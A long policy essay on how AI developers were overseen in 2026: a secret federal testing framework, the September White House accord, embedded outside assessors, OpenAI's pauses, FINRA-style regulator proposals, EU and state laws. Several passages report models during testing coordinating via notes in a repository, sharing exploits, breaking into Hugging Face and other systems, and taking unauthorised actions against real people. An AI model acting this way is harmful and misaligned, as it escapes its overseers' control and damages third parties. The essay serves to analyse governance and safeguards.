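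The government did not publish the framework, and criticism came from opposite sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, feared that officials were creating a licensing system in secret. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models that looked "government-approved". The secrecy gives all three complaints some merit. If a company skips the review or submits a weaker version of its model, the public will have no way to know.

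The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Voluntary schemes usually have this weakness, since the companies outside them may present the greatest danger, but here the government itself seems to have decided what to exclude.

A more basic problem is that several of the worst known incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models. According to an account of a conference talk by OpenAI researchers, agents evaluating an unreleased model in May began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. They shared partial exploits and divided up the work, and some later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models during safety tests. Britain's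 AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July tests of two models, after it deliberately gave them internet access.

A review in the last 30 days before release comes too late to prevent accidents like these. The framework may help a little, because it reportedly requires developers to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit their own employees' use of it. But a developer could have been using the model internally for months before submitting it.

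### The accord of September 2026

The Hugging Face break-in led to lawsuits and to calls from inside the industry for a slower pace. On 29 September 2026 Trump met technology executives at the White House, and six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

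The accord has four parts, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company will adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models, where alignment means how far a model does what its developers intend. It will give the staff who oversee these controls enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. It will also hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review its internal and external auditors' reports.

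The text gave no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over the companies. On 4 October he announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

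| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

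LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, while a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord itself "nonbinding". The difference is small in practice because, according to LaCasse, nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

Supporters see the accord as a reasonable first step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but notes that it leaves other questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with room for innovation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.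 Some signatories claimed less, with Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both calling the accord a start.

Critics doubt that the companies will police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on internet policy, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord in some form or had promised them before.

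The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in that its steps are few and specific, and most have dates, so it will be easier to tell whether a company has taken them. A board committee that hears from internal and external auditors is also familiar from financial reporting, where it has helped directors learn of problems that managers would rather hide.

But financial auditors work to published standards, and a listed company that skips its audit breaks the law. Under the accord, each company writes the standards for its own controls, and the auditor judges whether those controls work. A company could set modest standards and pass easily without becoming any safer, as with Responsible Care's certificates. Stan observes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines require a company to announce its plan for controls, but not to publish the auditor's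 findings. The last deadline requires companies only to "aim" to hold a meeting.

### Outside assessors

Two of the signatories have given better evidence of change since the summer. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

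OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements let assessors see much more than a company's own documents, which were all that Wang and colleagues could review. An assessor who works inside a developer can see how it uses a model before release, when many of the accidents of 2026 took place. The assessors also come from outside the company, unlike the Boeing engineers who approved their own employer's designs, and they can tell the public what they find, which INPO's inspectors never do.

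The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a public agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR can only publish its findings, and the developer let it in voluntarily. The value of its assessments will depend largely on what can be redacted and what the assessors are allowed to examine. A narrow redaction may protect a trade secret but also remove the one detail that shows how serious a problem is. The agreed scope matters even more, as it did when Facebook passed the Global Network Initiative's assessment despite its role in Myanmar. The first reports from inside OpenAI will be worth reading partly to learn what the assessors could not examine.

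### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its work, which costs a company more than making a promise or publishing a report. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September it halted the introduction of a new model over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

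The lasting changes may matter more than the short pauses. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must review the evidence that a model is safe before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, so it is a natural thing for the new assessors to check.

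Crediting these steps to OpenAI's earlier promises would be too generous. The company had signed the White House commitments and the Seoul pledge and published a safety framework long before the accidents. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without the proper checks. The promises were in force throughout, but OpenAI paused only after its models had escaped.

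OpenAI's framework may still have helped indirectly, by providing the company with staff who knew how to run a safety review and with terms for explaining the pause. No one outside the company can say how much difference this made.

### Competition, alarm and government pressure

Competition is the best explanation for the promises that companies weakened. Anthropic named it as a reason for dropping its guarantee, and OpenAI wrote a similar reason into its framework a year earlier. Competition probably also led OpenAI to hurry its testing, although the company has not said so. The evidence is mostly the companies' own explanations, and a company may blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway. But two rivals gave this reason, and theory would predict that competition weakens promises when companies cannot check on one another.

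Restraint is still possible under competition. OpenAI stopped its most important training for 11 days while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, and no evidence has appeared that a competitor overtook it as a result. But the pause was too short to show much about whether a company could withstand a six-month pause, the kind that worried Anthropic.

Public alarm seems to have caused the pauses. OpenAI announced the first in the weeks when it, Anthropic and Meta were all disclosing break-ins, and the second followed a new failure of its own. Both began before the White House accord, so the accord cannot have caused them. A company whose model has just escaped would have reason to stop even if nobody else knew, so the effect of alarm is hard to separate from a wish to fix a dangerous fault. But OpenAI had carried on after staff warned it of the weakness earlier, which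 suggests that publicity made a difference.

Government pressure has worked best at getting companies to sign agreements and set up procedures. The Seoul deadline prompted a burst of new frameworks, and the task force got six competitors to accept the same dates for hiring auditors. This pressure may also have encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI to admit assessors, since both announced their arrangements within two months of signing an accord that called for outside audits. But such agreements take time to negotiate, and the companies may have begun talks before September.

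Governments have had less success in changing what companies do when the changes are expensive or time-consuming, and the US federal government has not tried very hard. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But on the day he signed it, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and the Speaker of the House said that events had overtaken Congress's earlier proposals. Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts that companies will show little restraint if they see no real prospect of a law. State laws, such as California's requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks, have provided some of the pressure that the federal government has not. A federal law may also have become more likely since the November 2026 elections, because Democrats will lead the next Congress and LaCasse reports that its members are preparing for new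 debates on AI safety.

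## Industry bodies with a regulator behind them

The federal government had no legal means of enforcing the promises AI companies made to it. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), by contrast, writes legally binding rules under a public agency that can overrule it. The United States has relied on SROs for decades in finance and since 2007 in electricity. In 2026 several people with influence over AI policy proposed one for frontier AI developers.

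### How FINRA works

FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, grew out of a much lighter system. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves and gave the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) powers to hold in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared these powers to a shotgun kept "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". Gaps in the exchanges' performance led Congress to widen the SEC's authority in 1975, according to a Cato Institute essay on FINRA and AI. Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

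A brokerage firm now has to belong to FINRA to trade securities, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do so. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts FINRA's membership at more than 3,000 firms and its budget at $1.3 billion, nearly as much as the SEC's. Industry fees fund FINRA. Its board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

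FINRA drafts its own rules. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major one needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them.

FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected breaches. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

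### FINRA's record

Researchers can't compare members with non-members, because every broker belongs to FINRA, but they can study how common misconduct is and what happens to the people responsible. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses FINRA's public records for 2005 to 2015. About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new offence. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found work at another firm in the industry within a year.

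This is a poor result for a body that can bar people for life. But the study was possible only because FINRA publishes disciplinary records by name, which few bodies that run voluntary codes do.

Other critics say that FINRA is too gentle with firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. If he is right, these firms save money by breaking the rules, even under a compulsory body. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but didn't use it in the first year. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so its count is not neutral, but FINRA's decision to label no firms that year is still hard to defend.

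Two finance professors exposed one of the worst failures in 1994, when they noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and the dealers' profits high, and FINRA's predecessor had not stopped it. The SEC responded by requiring more diversity on its governing board, including seats for the public. Both FINRA and the SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, even though the SEC had received detailed warnings. FINRA then set up an office for whistleblowers.

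Thomas reports that the SEC's reviews of the SRO model have consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC would have to do FINRA's work if FINRA didn't, so its opinion should carry somewhat less weight. FINRA's record shows that a supervised SRO can inspect thousands of firms and punish many offenders. It is not known whether a public agency with the same budget would do better.

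### Electricity before and after binding standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a better test of what legal force adds, because it ran a voluntary system for almost 40 years. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Canada. It wrote standards for keeping the grid stable but could not penalise a company for ignoring them.

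On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. Its alarm software had stopped working, so its operators did not realise what was happening. The failure spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force from the two countries found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards, and recommended making the standards compulsory.

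Congress agreed to binding rules in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write and enforce them, and 83 standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The before-and-after evidence is thin. No blackout on the scale of 2003 occurred in the next 15 years. But such blackouts had occurred in 1965 and 2003, and if they happen once every 40 years on average, the chance of having none in any 15-year period is about two in three. Smaller failures continued. In September 2011 a fault in Arizona cut power to 2.7 million customers, and investigators found that operators had again failed to see problems developing on neighbouring networks.

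Texas shows the limits of binding rules more clearly. A cold spell shut down power plants there in February 2011. Staff at FERC and NERC recommended better protection against cold weather, and NERC published voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a colder storm froze plants and gas supplies, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. The first binding cold-weather standards took effect in 2023.

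The system's design partly caused the delay. Utilities and other interested parties vote on NERC's draft standards. Thomas (2026) explains in a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can change FINRA's rules itself.

Horse racing allows a rare comparison between tracks that a self-regulatory organization oversees and tracks that it doesn't. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which operates under the Federal Trade Commission, began enforcing track-safety rules in 2022, but some states' tracks remained outside it. By the authority's own count, racing killed 0.90 horses per 1,000 starts at its tracks in 2024 and 1.76 at the others. Some of this gap may exist because the outside tracks were more dangerous to begin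 with. The fall in the rate at the authority's own tracks, from 1.23 in 2023, is more encouraging, although deaths had been falling since before the authority existed.

### The 2026 proposals for AI

By the summer of 2026, the companies had a reason to want a regulator, since a standing body with known rules would at least be predictable. In June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request. Both companies called the measures excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

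Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI in April. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the structure in June and named it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Within days it emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration.

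| | Hassabis | Google | Treasury-backed plan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers whose models reach benchmark scores; voluntary at first | Developers of frontier models | Not public | All frontier developers, by law |
| Supervisor | A federal body, not named | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | SEC | A new agency within Commerce |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Independent directors and industry | Not public | Independent majority of two or three seats |
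| Funding | Mostly industry | Industry | Undecided | A levy on companies that supply computing power |
| Checks | Tests in the 30 days before release | Yearly audits of procedures, later of models | Undecided | Audits from training to use, including models only staff use |

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could release it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. A shared slowdown would ease the fear that led Anthropic to drop its guarantee, but Hassabis does not say who would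 order the slowdown or how.

Google's version is less strict at first. Auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, and the developer could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The reports would be confidential.

Thomas's design is the most complete. It would cover any developer maintaining a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations (100 million billion billion), until the supervisor could replace that threshold with a test of what models can do. The supervisor, not the SRO, would control the threshold, because incumbents could otherwise use it to decide who bears the costs and who gets a vote. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones.

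He borrows from both finance and electricity for rule-making. The supervisor could demand a rule on a subject by a deadline, as FERC can, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Every rule would need the supervisor's approval. These powers would address the weakness that left Texas without a winter standard, provided the supervisor noticed the danger.

The SRO would audit developers and apply lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring. The supervisor would keep the power to impose large fines or suspend a model, and could act directly if the SRO did not. Thomas estimates that good engineers cost about $1 million a year each, more than the civil service can pay. Each developer's safety officers would sign off its evaluations and could need a licence from the SRO, which they could lose as well as their job.

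Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead prefers a federal agency like the one for aviation, with power from its first day to block a release.

### Where the plans stand

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That now looks very unlikely. The administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI SRO, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that work on it stopped. President Trump's June order on model testing had already ruled out its own use to create compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Instead, the voluntary accord followed in September.

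Congress has not agreed on an alternative. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A day later, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework with a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

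Thomas suggests that the president could act without new legislation by using the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that met the resulting standards. Government contracts are valuable, but a developer could still decline them, and making membership compulsory would require Congress to pass a law.

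Starting with a voluntary system may also delay a compulsory one for a long time. Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's magazine, *Fortune*, that he understood the pragmatic case but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory. Two earlier cases support his concern. Brokers did not have to join their association until more than four decades after Congress authorised it, and utilities spent nearly as long under voluntary standards before a blackout led to a change in the law.

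### Capture and industry funding

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI might have a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical brokerage. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts that such bodies could play a narrow part in AI regulation but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. He warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. A coalition of campaign groups goes further in a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), which asks that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards and require independent audits.

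Funding is one source of the worry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the proposals with credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers paid to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is only partly fair, because an issuer that disliked its rating could switch to another agency, whereas a developer would have to pay a compulsory SRO whatever the SRO found. Thomas's levy on computing providers would further weaken the link between funding and findings, since no single developer could threaten to withhold the money.

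The usual way to guard against capture is to give public governors a majority, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that these governors' interests can gradually shift too. They therefore propose dividing the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means, companies would fund shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. Companies would have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

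This is a stronger safeguard than a balanced board, but it requires finding neutral funding, and the public-interest institutions would have to hire from the same expensive pool of engineers. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency everything an SRO offers, including high salaries and industry fees, but argues that it never does. So the case for an SRO depends more on Congress being unwilling to fund a capable regulator than on industry being good at policing itself.

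Companies can also influence oversight by shaping which problems it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A body created to test for weapons and cyberattacks will have little reason to examine lost jobs or discrimination. That narrow focus is acceptable for a specialist regulator, as long as Congress doesn't assume the regulator covers all of AI's harms.

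### Constitutional limits on private power

The US Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate as long as public officials keep the final authority. In 2024, at an early stage of a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. The horse-racing authority has faced similar lawsuits.

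Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, Morgan (2026) makes the more sweeping argument in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is itself unconstitutional and nobody should copy it. The Constitution requires officials with real executive power to take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation, and FINRA enforces federal law without any such officials. The foundation has made this argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. A ruling in its favour would disrupt the regulation of every American broker, which may make judges cautious.

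The argument is still directly relevant to Thomas's design. Thomas wants an SRO board that the president cannot remove, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. That independence is close to what Morgan considers unlawful.

Closer public control would reduce the legal risk, but the Cato Institute observes that approvals and appeals bring back the delays that an SRO is supposed to avoid. It proposes several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows its subject, such as the health department for biological risks. These bodies would test and audit models, while decisions to fine a company or block a model would be made by the agency or promptly reviewed by it before taking effect. Competing evaluators could improve the tests, but companies would look for the easiest one, as bond issuers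 did, and Cato accepts that a common federal minimum would be necessary. No existing agency is clearly responsible, either, for a model that escapes its developer's control.

Because of the legal cases, a private body probably cannot be the only one able to stop a dangerous release quickly. Its supervisor would need enough engineers to judge an urgent warning within hours or days, which limits how much a private body can reduce the need for public expertise.

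### Secrecy

A report on how a model helped to design a weapon could be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced such information, and that a body with access to every unreleased model would be a major target for spies. They propose three levels of disclosure, with ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with clearance. They want these levels settled before the first dangerous discovery, because officials tend to expand secrecy when nobody has limited it.

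CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the Trump administration's framework for testing models was still unpublished, which supports the concern. The rules on which models need testing and what happens after a failure do not need to be secret, though test questions may, and FINRA publishes its equivalent rules.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis and Google both want the rules to cover foreign models. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without getting a vote, as foreign companies do when they list on American stock exchanges. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model to American customers only after the SRO had certified it.

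Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone with a copy can run them. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would test them at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company using one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that this would reach most businesses but not a determined individual. Such a person may be a greater danger than the businesses. Kahn points out that a government could also build a model for its own military without seeking access to the American market.

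Allies might help close some of these gaps. Google proposes that countries recognise one another's approvals. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to trust an American body funded by American companies, so they would reserve seats on it for allied governments from the start.

### Immature tests

AI evaluators have no settled method, whereas an aircraft inspector knows roughly what a safe aircraft looks like. Nguyen and colleagues explain that models soon score close to the maximum on a benchmark, that testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model. They recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and saying openly that early results are provisional.

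In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, certifying companies' processes had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. Google's plan to begin with procedural audits risks the same result. Process checks would be more useful if auditors also watched how staff used unreleased models, as Thomas proposes, because several of the 2026 accidents happened before the models were released.

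Immature tests are a reason to give a failure more weight than a pass. A model may behave well only because it faced the wrong test, but if it breaks out of a test environment, the danger is real even if the test is crude.

### The European code of practice

The European Union uses a different hybrid, in which a law sets the duties and a code describes one way to meet them. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code of practice. The drafting was itself a large multistakeholder exercise, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners complained that this gave developers too much influence.

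The final text appeared in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer decides in advance what level of risk it will not accept, but has to explain that level to a public authority. It also has to assess each model against that level, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

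More than two dozen companies signed the code within weeks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. The Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and could take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them. Meta therefore gains much less by refusing than it would under a voluntary code, and free-riding is harder.

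The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or withdrawal from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge much about whether the code works. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025.

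### State laws that make safety frameworks compulsory

Three American states have given legal force to the safety frameworks that developers wrote for themselves. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets a penalty of up to $1 million per breach.

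New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315. From 2028 it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

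These laws make it riskier for a company to break a promise but let it decide what to promise. In California, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still drop its guarantee to pause development, but a company that kept such a guarantee in its published framework and ignored it would be breaking the law.

The laws passed partly because their demands were modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Developers have since come to support the laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a federal framework that builds on the three state laws, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* describes as "reverse federalism".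 One national law would spare companies from following several state laws, and most of its duties would already be familiar to them.

The dispute is over whether states could still require more than federal law does. The Senate draft would override state laws, while the groups behind ARI's letter want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Illinois has the most at stake, because a federal law without an audit requirement could cancel the state's compulsory audits before the first one takes place.

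## Whether the evidence applies to catastrophic and irreversible harm

Most of the evidence on private oversight comes from cases where the harm was limited. After a chemical leak, a broker's fraud or a factory fire, companies could usually pay some of the damages, and the industry could change its rules. AI developers and their critics use this evidence to argue about harm that might leave nobody able to pay damages or change the rules.

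### Four positions

Some people want companies to act first, because companies know the most and can move soonest. Felstead argues that governments are so distant from frontier developers that pressure for safety may have to come from inside the companies, though he also sees a role for law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his version a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that adopts a good practice attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and the effect can reach only practices that applicants and customers notice.

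Others, including supporters of a supervised SRO, think voluntary bodies work only under a public regulator, and Amodei has moved close to this view. In his November essay, he calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside companies, and would limit how soon a developer could use a new model to build the next one. He describes Anthropic's recent voluntary measures as first steps towards such a framework.

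On 16 September 2026, a broad coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. The coalition said that the most advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. It asked Congress to let government set mandatory standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to pass stricter laws. It accepted that voluntary agreements had brought some progress, but objected that they let companies decide how open to be. Recent incidents supported its complaints about companies, but it offered less evidence that government would set better standards.

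A fourth view is that no country can do enough alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement.

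### What a company can lose

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves society $100 million a year (0.1% of $100 billion), which is $60 million more than it costs. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so the measure saves the developer only $10 million a year on average. A developer that considers only its own money would pay for the measure only if it stood to lose at least $40 billion.

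An industry code can reduce this problem when a single disaster would ruin many companies. If it would bankrupt ten developers worth $10 billion each, the measure would save the group $100 million a year. The members would then have good reason to make one another adopt it, as the nuclear utilities did through INPO. But each member would still gain by cheating, and even the group would ignore any damage beyond the $100 billion it could lose.

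Insurance could make up part of the difference. If the law required the developer to carry $30 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion, an insurer that understood the measure could charge up to $30 million a year less for a developer that adopted it. Together with the $10 million the developer saves directly, that would just cover the measure's cost. But the insurer would need access to $30 billion and a way to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Under American nuclear law, reactor owners share the damages from any one accident, but only up to about $16 billion in total. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that courts award extra damages after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they can still afford to.

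The largest developers may soon have much more to lose than the company in the example. A company worth $2 trillion, the valuation Anthropic hopes to reach, could pay for a $100 billion disaster. But much larger disasters are possible. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the coronavirus pandemic would cost the United States alone $16 trillion. A developer also pays only if a court holds it responsible, and its responsibility would be hard to establish if a stranger had used its model to design a pathogen.

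Executives have more at stake than their shares, since a global catastrophe could kill them and their families. This is a reason to take their warnings seriously, but it gives the public only limited protection, because an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway will see little benefit in holding back.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that regulation should add to companies' existing liability without replacing or weakening it. Mowshowitz, a writer who wants much stricter limits on AI than Amodei does, agrees that liability is not enough on its own.

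### Learning without a catastrophe

Many of the stronger safety bodies, such as INPO and the Bangladesh Accord, began after disasters. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in international rules. The Chernobyl accident led to nuclear safety norms, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to tougher rules for banks. Experts had understood these dangers for years, but governments acted only once a failure had made the consequences of inaction unacceptable.

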